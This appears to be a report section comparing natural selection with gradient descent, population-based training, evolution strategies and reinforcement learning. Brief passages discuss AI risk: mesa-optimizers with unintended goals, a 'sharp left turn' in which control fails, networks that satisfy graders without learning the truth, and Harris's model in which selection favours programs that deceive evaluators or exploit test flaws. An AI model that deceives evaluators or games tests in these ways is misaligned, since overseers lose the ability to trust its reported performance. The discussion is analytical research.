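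With several traits, the variance becomes a table of variances and covariances. Suppose selection favours taller plants and leaf width does not itself affect fitness. Both traits have a heritable variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.5. If the selection gradient for height is 1, mean height rises by 1 and mean leaf width by 0.5, because tall plants also tend to have wide leaves. Plain gradient descent would change only mean height.

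### Frank's derivation from the Price equation

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives a common form for Lande's equation, gradient descent and many other learning methods. He starts with the Price equation. In it, selection changes the mean of a trait z by Cov(w, z), where w is relative fitness, which has a mean of 1. If f is the slope of the line that best predicts w from z, then by definition Cov(w, z) = Var(z) × f.

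In the earlier example of two plants, the variance in height was 0.25 and the slope of relative fitness on height was 2/3. Their product, 1/6, is how much selection alone would have raised the mean height.

For many traits or weights, the general form is:

change = Mf + b + noise

Frank calls f the force and M the metric, which stretches or shrinks the movement in each direction. The bias, b, covers changes that don't come from the force, such as the momentum that some training methods carry over from earlier steps. In a population, M is the table of variances and covariances. In plain gradient descent, M is the learning rate, which is the same in every direction. Newton's method takes longer steps where the landscape is straight and shorter ones where it curves sharply.

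To get from a population to a single network, Frank lets the members become more and more alike. The slope of fitness on the trait then approaches the slope of the landscape at one point. But the variance also approaches zero, and with no variance Mf is zero and the trait doesn't change. Frank therefore replaces the variance with a metric that the algorithm's designer chooses. So gradient descent has the same form as natural selection, with the learning rate in place of the variance, but it isn't what is left of natural selection when a population shrinks to one member.

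Frank's defence is that the mean's movement depends only on quantities such as the metric, the force and the bias, so if we know these, the frequencies of different members don't help us predict where it goes next. He is right about the mean, but it follows that his general form can't show whether there was selection. Frank puts a gradient step in the term that came from the covariance, while for a single network the same step belongs in E(wΔz) in the original Price equation. He himself describes his law at this stage as "simply a notational partition of change into specific parts".

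He also describes stochastic gradient descent as a "quasi-population" method because it averages slopes over a batch. The members of this quasi-population are slopes calculated from different training examples. The slopes don't reproduce, and the step doesn't change the examples.

### Random mutation that follows the slope

Neuroevolution trains neural networks by mutation and selection. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) studies one of the simplest versions, which uses a single network and calculates no gradients. At each step, the program adds a small random number to each weight. If the loss doesn't rise, it keeps the change. If the loss rises by ΔU, it keeps the change with probability e^(−βΔU), where β sets how strict the rule is, and otherwise restores the old weights.

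Suppose there is one weight, the slope of the loss is 1, and β is 10. A mutation of −0.01 lowers the loss, so the program always keeps it. A mutation of +0.01 raises the loss by 0.01, so the program keeps it about 90% of the time. The weight therefore drifts toward lower loss, although mutations are equally likely in either direction. If the mutations have a standard deviation of σ, the average movement per attempt is −(βσ²/2) × slope. This is a step of gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2.

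With σ at 0.01, the average movement is 0.0005 per attempt, far smaller than a typical mutation. If the slope stayed at 1, the drift would be 0.05 after 100 attempts and the random scatter about 0.1. After 10,000 attempts, the drift would be 5 and the scatter about 1. A single run therefore follows gradient descent with added noise, and averaging many independent runs removes the noise.

If the program rejects every change that raises the loss, the average movement still points straight downhill, but its length no longer depends on how steep the slope is. Whitelam and colleagues identify this with clipped gradient descent, which limits step size.

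They tested this strict version on small networks that had to reproduce a sine wave. One had 90 parameters, and another had eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters. For the deeper network, averaging 100 mutation runs gave almost the same network as gradient descent. With larger mutations the two no longer matched, although the mutated networks could still learn. With very large mutations they stopped learning.

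The result is exact only as the size of the mutations approaches zero, and it requires the loss to depend on the weights in a fixed way. If β is finite, mutations must also change the loss so little that βΔU stays small. Methods in which networks exchange information or mutate their structure do not reduce to simple gradient descent. Whitelam and colleagues stress that "a population of individuals is not required" for their result, so it doesn't show that gradient descent has a hidden population.

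### What a shared equation leaves open

The shared equation supports conclusions about where a process will go. When steps are small, both methods move downhill at a predictable average speed, and both can settle in a nearby low point that isn't the lowest. Whitelam and colleagues point out that a given network will respond to new inputs in the same way whichever method produced it.

The derivation by Whitelam and colleagues doesn't show whether a process is Darwinian. They adapted it from 1990s work on particles. If x is the position of a particle in a thick fluid and the loss is its potential energy, the same equation describes how the particle drifts and jiggles, even though the particle doesn't evolve by natural selection.

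Even the mutation program is hard to classify. A programmer could save each mutated network as a new file, compare it with the old one and delete the one that performs worse. Two individuals would then compete for one place, so α would be 1, and the offspring would closely resemble its parent. But the programmer could also change a single file and undo the change when it fails, much as Ashby's homeostat tried one arrangement after another. Both programs would produce the same sequence of surviving networks. Plain gradient descent is easier to classify because it calculates the slope from the current weights without creating a competing network.

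The equation also doesn't show that two processes can follow the same average path while one needs far more attempts. In a network with 7,489 parameters, a random mutation is typically about 87σ long, since the changes to all the weights add up. Under the strict rule, the average progress downhill is only about 0.4σ, less than half a percent of the mutation's length, whereas a full gradient step points straight downhill.

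### From evolution to trained networks

Some arguments treat evolution as evidence about AI, which goes well beyond noting that evolution and gradient descent share an equation. An influential early example is *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Hubinger and colleagues. They call the training algorithm the base optimizer, and they call the network it produces a mesa-optimizer if the network itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. (Section 11 discusses what should count as an optimizer.) They ask when training will produce a mesa-optimizer and what objective it will have. They illustrate this with evolution, which favoured genes that spread but produced humans who pursue many things besides having descendants.

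One example is enough to show that a process that selects things by some criterion can produce things with other goals. *the evolution argument sucks*, a critical essay, accepts this weak claim. The inference doesn't depend on any of the five dimensions, only on a process that scores results and a product complex enough to have goals. It doesn't show how likely the mismatch is.

### Whether abilities will suddenly leap

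Humans changed little genetically while their technology advanced enormously, so some writers expect AI systems to make a similar "sharp left turn", in which their abilities suddenly leap ahead and methods for controlling them fail. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the human leap happened because culture let people pass on some of what they learned, whereas most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies.

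Pope estimates that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one in that time. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives them, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. This estimate is crude because it assumes that one brain update is worth at least as much as a generation of selection on a whole genome, but it shows how much learning could have been lost when people died.

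The inference depends on H, the fidelity of inheritance, applied to what individuals learn. According to Pope, this fidelity was close to zero before human culture and rose sharply with it. Gradient descent doesn't lose learning in this way, because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. Pope argues that to repeat the human case, developers would have to build an inner learner whose training objective leaves out human values, give it billions of times more optimization than the outer process, and let it run without intervention.

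In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects to Pope's further claim that evolution should then play no part in forecasts of AI progress. He calls this "quite a leap", since the same standard would rule out most arguments from historical comparison. The objection seems right, because explaining one sudden advance removes a reason to expect another from the same cause, but not every reason to expect one. Pope himself thinks rapid progress could come from AI systems that do AI research or gather their own training data.

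*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* calls parts of Pope's evolutionary history misleading. His claim that genes are the only way other animals pass on information is too strong, because a rat pup can learn food preferences from its mother. H for learned behaviour was therefore above zero before humans, so we need to explain why a difference of degree had such large effects. A commenter on Pope's essay adds that farming societies later outpaced other human groups that already had culture, so cultural inheritance alone doesn't explain that second jump.

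Pope's contrast also applies better to training than to use. A language model can now write a long chain of reasoning while it works on a problem, but its weights keep none of it unless developers train on the result. This is closer to the case of an animal whose learning is lost when it dies. If models could pass on more of that work, the effect would depend on how much of it is worth keeping, and we can't infer that from the history of human culture.

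### Whether training produces the intended goals

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025, according to *IABIED Book Review*), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares infer from evolution that training will give AI systems strange preferences, whatever developers train them to prefer. Our ancestors evolved a taste for sugar, for example, and people now like ice cream, which those ancestors never encountered. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls the inference from evolution to AI "barely justified", and Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that the book offers no theory that data could refute.

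The inference depends on what each process shapes. Selection changes gene frequencies, and a brain then develops and learns under the genes' influence, whereas gradient descent directly changes the network that people will use. Pope therefore treats ancestral and modern humans as separate training runs, because each brain learned from scratch in its own surroundings, and denies that modern humans resemble a trained system in a new environment. *the evolution argument sucks* adds that genes could hardly specify an adult who reliably wants something as abstract as genetic fitness. The equivalent in AI would be to choose a network's architecture and training settings and hope that the right goals emerge.

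This objection is better than the complaint that developers don't train AI by evolution. Whitelam and colleagues showed that, with small enough mutations, replacing gradient descent with mutation and selection may barely change the trained network. The replacement would matter much more if the weights were only instructions for building another system that did its own learning.

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* takes the opposite view of the human example and argues that our species succeeded at what evolution selects for, because intelligence greatly increased our numbers. But fitness within a population is relative. If everyone had twice as many children, the human population would grow, but no gene would become more common relative to any other. The inference therefore depends on treating growth of the whole species as what selection favoured. Gradient descent doesn't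 have this ambiguity, because a network's loss doesn't depend on how other networks perform.

*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* proposes a closer comparison, with breeders who select animals for a chosen task. In both breeding and training, people set the criterion and can change it when they dislike the results. But breeders still work with a population and select genes, not the learned contents of a brain, so the objection about genes and brains still applies.

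One commenter on *the evolution argument sucks* restates the worry without appealing to evolution. A low loss shows that a network did well on its training data, but not how, and networks that work in different ways may behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. For example, two networks could answer every training question correctly, one by working out the truth and the other by predicting what the grader would accept. The argument doesn't depend on a population, heredity or competition, and researchers can test it directly on trained networks.

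## Population-based training and other evolutionary algorithms

Gradient descent changes one network at a time, but developers can train many networks at once and replace the worst with copies of the best. The networks then have parents and offspring, so the population can be scored on all five dimensions.

### Population-based training

Before training a network, developers choose its hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that control how it learns. A poor choice can ruin the training, and the best choice may change along the way. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, proposed a method that adjusts the settings as training goes on:

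1. Many networks train in parallel by gradient descent, each with its own weights and settings.
2. At intervals, the program scores every network.
3. If a network is in the bottom 20%, the program overwrites its weights and settings with those of a random network from the top 20%.
4. The program multiplies each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2, and training resumes.

In another version, the program compares a network with another chosen at random, and copies the second over the first only if the second's recent scores are significantly better. The score can differ from the loss that gradient descent reduces. For translation, the score was BLEU, which measures how closely the output matches human translations. Gradient descent usually can't optimise BLEU directly.

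In a population of 40, each round replaces eight networks. If one network and its copies always ranked highest, their number would on average double each round until it reached eight, then grow by eight per round, filling the population after about seven rounds. Real lineages took over more slowly, but in each of the two family trees that Jaderberg and colleagues plotted, all the final networks descended from a single initial network.

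The main results compare the method with training the same number of networks separately or, for translation, with carefully tuned settings:

| Task | Networks | Without copying | With copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D mazes and puzzles | 40 | 93% of human score | 106% |
| Atari games | 80 | 147% of human score | 181% |
| StarCraft II exercises | 30 | 36% of human score | 39% |
| English-to-German translation | 32 | 22.30 BLEU | 22.65 BLEU |

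Small populations did worse. On the game Ms. Pac-Man, copying raised the best score from 6,506 to 9,001 with 80 networks but made almost no difference with ten.

These results date from 2017, and researchers have since changed the method in several ways. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (2025) describes one variant that predicts which settings will work instead of altering them at random, and another that runs several subpopulations to make the search less greedy.

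Language models are a recent application. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, note that developers have made little use of the method in post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. They trained eight copies of a model by trial and error on tasks that a program can check. Because the scores were noisy, they replaced models more cautiously. If a model in the bottom quarter was slightly behind the best, they kept its weights and altered only its settings. If it was far behind, they gave it a stronger model's weights and took each setting, with equal probability, from the stronger model or the weaker one.

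On a set of logic puzzles, the eight models averaged 77.6% with this method and 75.4% when they trained separately. When the researchers deliberately started with poor settings, the models averaged 76.4% with the method and 40.9% separately. Copying without altering the settings gave 70.1%.

### Placing population-based training in the space

No source here places population-based training in Godfrey-Smith's space, so the scores below are this report's own. Copying accuracy is perfect for the weights, and each copied setting differs from the original by only 20%. α is close to 1 because every copy replaces another network. C is probably fairly high, although Jaderberg and colleagues found that on Atari a new setting could make a network's score drop sharply, even late in training.

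S is high because all the networks face the same task, so their success depends mostly on their own weights and settings. Luck can still matter. A mediocre network may get a lucky test score, which lowers S. A network may also find a good strategy by chance during training, which changes its weights. This difference is intrinsic but has an accidental cause, like an animal's burns from a lightning strike, except that the network's offspring inherit it. Jaderberg and colleagues consider the rapid spread of such chance discoveries an advantage of the method.

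The biggest difference between population-based training and biological evolution is that offspring inherit everything their parents learned. Suppose five networks score 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60. Replacing the worst with a copy of the best raises the mean from 50 to 54. If training then adds 10 points to each network, the mean rises to 64. In the Price equation, the covariance term accounts for the 4 points gained by copying, and E(wΔz) accounts for the 10 gained by training.

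The proportions depend on the task. In the puzzle experiment, selection and new settings added only about 2 points over separate training when the models started with good settings, but about 35 when they started with poor ones. The gain was larger with poor settings because the separately trained models improved at first and then got much worse. This is evidence against Gabora's claim that selection works only if offspring don't inherit acquired traits.

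*Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026) models population-based training as continuous training with occasional jumps in which networks copy fitter ones. The training is transformational and the jumps are variational. In this model, a network that scores one point higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be copied.

### Whether selection explains new abilities

Selection gives a distribution explanation of why one lineage's settings became common, and it can also help explain the origin of a new sequence of settings. If each copying event multiplies the learning rate by 0.8 or 1.2, reducing it to a tenth takes at least 11 steps. A lineage that changed its rate at random would have a 1 in 2,048 chance of taking 11 downward steps in a row. If each reduction helps, selection preserves it and gives the next one more chances to occur. In machine translation, population-based training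 found a sequence of learning rates much like the one experts had tuned by hand.

Abilities are harder to explain this way because gradient descent produces most of the changes in the weights. For example, some networks learned to remember where a goal was in a maze. Selection helped by determining which partly trained networks received further training, and in how many copies. Similarly, when one useful mutation spreads, another has more chances to occur alongside it. With 20 networks, the best score on this maze was 82 with separate training and 96 with the full method. Copying only the settings gave 82, and copying only the weights gave 74.

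Xu and colleagues tested whether the population's advantage came only from finding better settings. On another set of tasks, they combined the final population's settings into one fixed configuration and trained eight new models with it from the start. These models did better than models with the original settings but worse than the population. The rest of the benefit must have come from inheriting partly trained weights, changing the settings over time, or both.

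Selection therefore contributes to origin explanations here, but it has few opportunities to build anything complex by itself. The translation networks trained for 400,000 steps and could copy one another every 2,000 steps, so there were at most 200 rounds of selection. Population-based training is clearly a minimal Darwinian population and scores near the paradigm region, but much of the novelty comes from a non-Darwinian process.

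### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies, a family of methods from the 1970s, sound more Darwinian than population-based training but are less so. In the version that Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used, the program keeps one list of weights, θ. Each round, it makes N altered versions by adding random noise σε to the weights, where σ sets the size of the noise. It scores each version and rescales the scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If Z is a version's rescaled score and η is the learning rate, the update is:

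new θ = θ + η × average of Zε

Suppose there is one weight, equal to 5, and σ is 0.1. If the two random values of ε are 1 and −1, the versions have weights of 5.1 and 4.9. If 5.1 scores higher, the rescaled scores are 1 and −1, so the average of Zε is 1. With a learning rate of 0.02, the weight becomes 5.02, which neither version had. The worse version contributed as much to the update as the better one, because its low score moved the weight away from 4.9.

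All the versions in the next round are centred on 5.02, so the version at 5.1 has no offspring of its own that resemble it more than they resemble the version at 4.9. The versions vary and differ in success, but their differences are not heritable, so they are at best a marginal Darwinian population (this placement is also new).

The members of an evolutionary algorithm's population may not exist as separate individuals. To save memory, Qiu and colleagues' program adds noise to a model's weights, tests the altered model, and then subtracts the same noise to restore the original. A population of 30 can therefore be one model that the program alters and restores 30 times.

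### Gradients and robustness

Evolution strategies are closely related to finite differences, which estimate a slope by changing the weights and comparing the new score with the original. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) shows that the two estimates differ only by the original score times the average of the random noise. This average shrinks towards zero as samples are added, so taking 100 times as many makes the difference about a tenth as large.

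Lehman and colleagues, however, argued in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (2017) that large noise changes what evolution strategies optimise. The method then maximises the average score of many altered networks, so it favours regions where altering the weights lowers the score only a little. Qiu and colleagues report that Lehman's group trained a network of about 167,000 weights both ways, and that the models produced by evolution strategies were more robust to changes in their weights.

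Suppose a weight scores 10 within 1 unit of one value, 8 within 6 units of a distant second value, and 0 elsewhere. If σ is 0.1, a cloud centred on the first value averages about 10 and one centred on the second averages 8. If σ is 2, most of the first cloud falls outside the narrow peak and its average drops to about 3.8, while the second still averages about 8, so the method would now rank the second value higher.

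The two papers are compatible. The convergence proof uses equally large alterations for both methods, whereas traditional finite differences use small ones to measure the slope at a single point. Lehman and colleagues left open how much robustness matters, and noted that large noise may be a poor choice if the goal is a single good network.

### Fine-tuning language models with 30 samples

Earlier work with evolution strategies used 10,000 or more samples per round for networks with at most a few million weights. Qiu and colleagues adjusted every weight of models with up to 8 billion, using only 30 samples per round. They compared the results with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods, on a task called Countdown. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 makes 950.

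| Model | Before fine-tuning | Best reinforcement learning result | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

The comparison seems fair in one respect, since Qiu and colleagues tuned the reinforcement learning settings for each model but used the same settings for all the evolution strategies runs. Countdown is one narrow task, though, so the advantage of evolution strategies may not carry over to other tasks.

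The success of such a small population is surprising, because 30 random directions cover almost none of a space with billions of dimensions. Perhaps many different small changes to a pretrained model can improve it on a task like this. The result does not make the method more Darwinian, however. The number of samples affects how accurately the program estimates the direction of improvement, but no sample's descendants compete with another's, whether there are 30 samples or 10,000.

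### Language models that write the variants

A language model can also produce the variation. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, language models rewrite parts of a computer program, an automatic test scores each new version, and a database stores versions for later rewriting. The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, applies a similar process to coding agents, each made up of a language model and the code that lets it use tools. An agent edits its own code, while the language model's weights stay the same. If the new agent works, it joins an archive from which the system picks later parents.

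Unlike the samples in evolution strategies, these programs have identifiable parents and can found lineages. Xu and colleagues list several successors from 2026, some of which change an agent's code and a model's weights together. They also ran preliminary tests in which a language model made the decisions in their own population method, but the results were fragile and depended heavily on the instructions' wording.

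The variation in these systems is directed, meaning that changes are more likely to help than random ones. If one in 1,000 random edits improves a program, but one in ten of a language model's edits does, the search needs a hundredth as many tests per improvement with the language model. In the Price equation, better edits raise E(wΔz), while the covariance still measures the advantage of the better parents.

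Directed variation also makes C less important. In the earlier two-site example, a population at 00 could not reach the better string 11 by changing one site at a time. A language model that understood the problem could change both sites at once. Its understanding would then explain most of how 11 arose, and selection would explain only why the model was editing that program rather than a worse one.

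### Programs that design their successors

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a more extreme case in which AI programs design their own successors. The possible programs form an infinite tree, and each has fixed probabilities of designing particular successors. People do not control these designs, but they control fitness, the amount of computing they allocate to a program's descendants. Harris assumes that programs do not communicate or adapt their designs to what other programs or people do.

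With exact copying, mean fitness can't fall. In each generation it rises by the variance in fitness divided by the mean, a result known as Fisher's fundamental theorem. If half a population has a fitness of 1 and the other half 3, the mean is 2 and the variance is 1, so the mean rises to 2.5.

Mutation removes this guarantee even in ordinary biology. A lineage on a high, narrow fitness peak may lose to one on a lower, broader peak, because more of the first lineage's mutants land off the peak. Evolution strategies with large noise also favour broad peaks, although they have no competing lineages.

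In Harris's model, fitness can fall forever if each program designs exactly one successor and each successor is worse than the last, because selection has no alternatives to favour. When there are several lineages, which one wins in the long run depends on how fast each grows, which Harris measures with a "lineage exponent". Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while B has a fitness of 1 and descendants with a fitness of 2. After ten generations, A's lineage has grown threefold and B's 512-fold.

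Harris proves that fitness concentrates on the highest reachable value under two further conditions: fitness has an upper limit, and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, whose descendants remain just like it. A weaker condition, that each program has at least a chance η of designing a successor as fit as itself, guarantees only a long-run growth rate of η times the maximum fitness. If η is 0.1 and the maximum is 10, the guaranteed rate is 1, which means no growth.

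Fidelity therefore matters even when variation is directed. As with Eigen's error threshold, a good design may be lost if its descendants keep changing. A program that always tries to improve itself could fail Harris's stronger condition, because it never leaves an unchanged copy.

A program can also have high fitness in this model without being useful to people. Harris shows that if deceiving human evaluators adds to a program's fitness, selection will favour deception as well as real capability. He suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement. This would help only if the tests measured the right thing, since selection would also favour programs that exploited flaws in the tests.

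### An independent ordering of search methods

Fernando, Szathmáry and Husbands (2012), in *Selectionist and evolutionary approaches to brain function*, ordered search methods by whether candidate solutions compete and pass on information. Their ordering provides a check on the placements above. They illustrate it with robots looking for the highest point on a mountainside:

| Type of search | What the robots do |
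|---|---|
| Solitary | One robot moves and keeps a new position if it is higher |
| Parallel | Several robots search independently |
| Parallel with competition | Higher robots get more turns to search |
| Competition and copying | Higher robots also bring lower ones to their positions |

Only the last type counts as natural selection by the biologist John Maynard Smith's definition, which requires things that multiply, inherit and vary. *Evolvable Neuronal Paths* points out that the third type also satisfies the Price equation, so a process can satisfy the equation even if nothing reproduces.

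Fernando and colleagues compared these types of search on a difficult robotics problem. A simulated robot had to approach a white triangle and ignore a rectangle while the lighting varied. Each method had 8 million attempts to find a good controller, and a perfect score was 1. Independent hill climbers, restarted from random points, averaged at most 0.15. A population that competed for search effort without copying averaged 0.38. The same algorithm with copying scored 1 in all 85 runs, although another evolutionary algorithm averaged 0.82.

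This is good evidence that copying can help, because the second and third methods in that comparison differed only in copying. But the researchers chose the problem because it was hard, and they note that hill climbing may do as well or better on landscapes with many smooth, easily reached peaks.

Gradient descent fits the first type, and Xu and colleagues' separately trained models fit the second. Population-based training fits the fourth, which agrees with its high scores in Godfrey-Smith's space. Evolution strategies are harder to place because they keep only one candidate from round to round, as in solitary search, but their samples pool information. In particle swarm optimisation, candidates move towards good positions that others have found. Fernando and colleagues put it in the fourth type, and by that standard evolution strategies might belong there too. Godfrey-Smith's space separates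 evolution strategies from population-based training more clearly, because pooling information doesn't give any sample its own offspring.

The scores below are new, and they describe typical versions of each method.

| Population | H | V | α | C | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks in population-based training | High: copies have the same weights and similar settings | Middling: one lineage takes over, but training and new settings keep its members different | Near 1: each copy takes another network's place | Fairly high: small changes usually have small effects, with occasional sharp drops | High: all face the same task, though test scores involve some luck |
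| Samples in evolution strategies | Near 0: no sample has offspring that resemble it in particular | Depends on the noise, which the program renews each round | No clear value: the program averages samples instead of choosing between them | Fairly high: small changes to weights usually change behaviour slightly | No strict value: scores depend on the weights, but samples do not reproduce |
| Programs that language models rewrite | Middling to high: unedited code stays the same, but one rewrite can replace most of a program | High: an archive can keep many different versions | Middling: programs compete to become parents, but losers can stay in the archive | Low to middling: one wrong line can break a program | High: the same automatic test scores every program |
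| Harris's self-designing programs | Anywhere from 0 to 1: successors may be locked copies or entirely new designs | Depends on the tree: zero if every program has one successor | Not specified: high if computing is scarce | Not specified: the model has no measure of how similar two programs are | 1 by assumption: fitness depends only on the program |

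## Reinforcement learning

Population-based training copies one network's weights over another's, so it is clear which network is the offspring of which. Reinforcement learning also makes successful kinds of behaviour more common, but it is much less clear that behaviour has offspring.

In reinforcement learning, a learner, usually called an agent, acts, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the action that earned it. The agent can be an animal or a program. The game theorists Mertikopoulos and Sandholm call "reinforcement learning" a catch-all term for learning in which past payoffs shape the probabilities of future choices. These probabilities make up the agent's policy. For example, a rat might press the left of two levers 30% of the time and the right one 70%. If only the left lever delivers food, the probability of pressing it will rise.

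### Selection within a lifetime

In the 1890s, the psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that opened when the cat pulled a loop or pressed a lever. A cat would scratch and push at everything until it happened to make the right movement. Over many trials, it stopped making the useless movements and escaped sooner. Thorndike summed this up in his law of effect, under which responses that lead to satisfaction become more likely in the same situation and those that lead to discomfort become less likely.

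In *Selection by Consequences* (1981), the psychologist B. F. Skinner argued that reinforcement learning is a second kind of selection, alongside natural selection and the evolution of cultures. As *Context, Consequence, Coincidence, and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* explains, Skinner thought it required animals to be susceptible to reinforcement by certain consequences and to have a supply of behaviour not already committed to particular stimuli. Reinforcement has little to select from when a behaviour always follows the same stimulus, as when an animal blinks at a puff of air.

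Reinforcement can make new behaviour likely to appear, as well as making existing behaviour more common. Suppose a rat presses a lever with an average force of 20 grams and a standard deviation of 5. If the forces are normally distributed, it will exceed 40 grams about once in 30,000 presses. A trainer who rewards only the harder presses might raise the average to 30. If the standard deviation stays the same, the rat will then exceed 40 grams about once in 44 presses. Skinner called this shaping. It provides the same kind of origin explanation as the one for an adaptation that needs two mutations, and it depends on continuity (C) because the trainer must reward intermediate forces too.

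Hull, Langman and Glenn (2001), in *A general account of selection*, tried to state what biological evolution, the immune system's response to infection, and learning by reinforcement have in common. In their account, selection requires repeated cycles of replication, variation and interaction with the environment, in which the interaction makes some things replicate more than others.

In a commentary published with the article, François Tonneau and Michel Sokolowski objected that the supposed replicators in learning do not replicate, and that the process looks more like directed mutation than natural selection. Their objection would put the improvement from learning in the Price equation's E(wΔz) term instead of its covariance term. The improvement from gradient descent also belongs in E(wΔz).

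### Whether acts have parents

*Behavior and the General Evolutionary Process* argues that behavioural change is descent with modification only if it is change in the composition of a population of behaviour. That population could consist of single acts, dispositions to act, or the probabilities in a policy.

Probabilities are the weakest candidate, because a probability of 0.3 measures how common something is, like the share of tall plants in a meadow, and is not one of the things being counted. Dispositions are real features of an animal, but a rat's disposition to press a lever normally persists and gets stronger without producing a second disposition. If the rat has several dispositions, their relative strengths change because each one changes, which makes the process transformational.

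Acts come and go, and later ones often resemble earlier ones. Godfrey-Smith's definition of a replicate can be used to test whether that resemblance is inheritance, because peculiarities of the earlier act should appear in the later one. When a rat happens to twist its paw while pressing a lever and gets food, the twist passes the test if the rat twists its paw more often afterwards, but not if the food only makes pressing in general more likely.

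An act cannot produce another act by itself, but this does not rule out reproduction, because Godfrey-Smith accepts scaffolded reproduction, such as that of a virus, which needs a cell. The bigger difficulty is that each press depends on a whole history of earlier presses. *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* handles this by allowing degrees of relatedness between acts. An earlier act counts as a source of later ones in proportion to the reinforcement it received, and its influence fades with time.

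Suppose a rat has made three presses, with forces of 10, 20 and 30 grams, and earned 0, 1 and 3 pellets. If we ignore the fading, the expected force of the next press is (20 × 1 + 30 × 3)/4, or 27.5 grams. The average force of the first three presses was 20 grams, so the increase is 7.5 grams, which equals the covariance between force and relative reinforcement.

The calculation works, but the parentage in it is stipulated. The method assigns three quarters of the next press's ancestry to the hardest of the earlier presses by counting pellets, not by tracing descent from particular presses. It therefore can't provide independent evidence that acts have parents.

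*Reconceptualizing the Interaction of Behavior and Environment* uses the same mathematics more modestly. It replaces the idea that food "strengthens" a response with the idea that an animal spends more time on behaviour that covaries with a predictor of fitness, such as food. This describes how the animal divides its time and doesn't require identifying any parents.

### The replicator equation

The strongest formal case for treating learning as selection comes from the replicator equation, the continuous-time version of the replicator dynamics model. If type i makes up a share pᵢ of a population and has fitness fᵢ, and f̄ is the mean fitness, then:

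rate of change of pᵢ = pᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Types with above-average fitness become more common, and those below average become rarer. Suppose there are two types with fitnesses f₁ > f₂, and let p be the share of the fitter one. The mean fitness f̄ is pf₁ + (1 − p)f₂, so f₁ − f̄ equals (1 − p)(f₁ − f₂), and p rises at the rate p(f₁ − f̄) = p(1 − p)(f₁ − f₂).

Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, showed that a simple learning rule from 1950s psychology converges to the replicator equation as its steps become small and frequent. In one version of the rule, payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and θ sets the step size. After an action with payoff u, the agent moves that action's probability a fraction θu of the way to 1 and reduces the others so that the total stays 1.

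Suppose an agent chooses between two actions with payoffs u₁ and u₂. It takes the first with probability p, and p then rises by θu₁(1 − p). It takes the second with probability 1 − p, and p then falls by θu₂p. The average change in p is therefore θp(1 − p)(u₁ − u₂), which is the replicator equation with payoffs in place of fitness.

The match holds only on average, so the steps must be small. Suppose the better action gives a reward of 1, the other gives 0.8, and p starts at 0.5. If θ is 0.5, there is a 35% chance that the agent takes the worse action in its first two choices, which lowers p to 0.18. If θ is 0.01, the same two choices lower p only to about 0.492, which later choices can reverse. Large steps have much the same effect as a small population, where drift can eliminate the better type. An earlier working paper by Börgers and Sarin gives conditions for the match and considers what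 happens when they do not hold.

The result shows that selection and one kind of learning can follow the same path, but not that the learner contains a population. Börgers and Sarin presented it as "a non-biological interpretation of evolutionary game theory", meaning that the equation can describe one individual changing its mind as well as many individuals reproducing at different rates.

### Policy gradients

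Modern programs usually learn differently, using a neural network that gives each action a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising e to each logit and dividing by the sum of the results for all the actions. A policy gradient method works like gradient descent, except that it changes the network's weights in the direction that most increases expected reward, instead of the direction that most reduces loss.

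Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, compared the ordinary softmax policy gradient with the replicator equation. If the program stores a separate logit for each action, the policy gradient changes each logit in proportion to

action's probability × (action's payoff − average payoff)

Suppose the better of two actions is chosen with probability p and gives a reward of 1, while the other gives 0. The average reward is then p. The better action's logit rises at a rate of p(1 − p) and the other's falls at the same rate, so the gap between them widens at a rate of 2p(1 − p). Since p rises at a rate of p(1 − p) per unit of gap, it grows at a rate of 2p²(1 − p)² overall.

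| Probability of the better action | Replicator equation | Softmax policy gradient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.0162 | 5.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0002 | about 50 |

A rare action has two disadvantages under the policy gradient. Its logit changes slowly because the action has little effect on expected reward, and a change in that logit hardly changes the action's probability. A rare type in a population has only one such disadvantage, which is that it has few members to reproduce.

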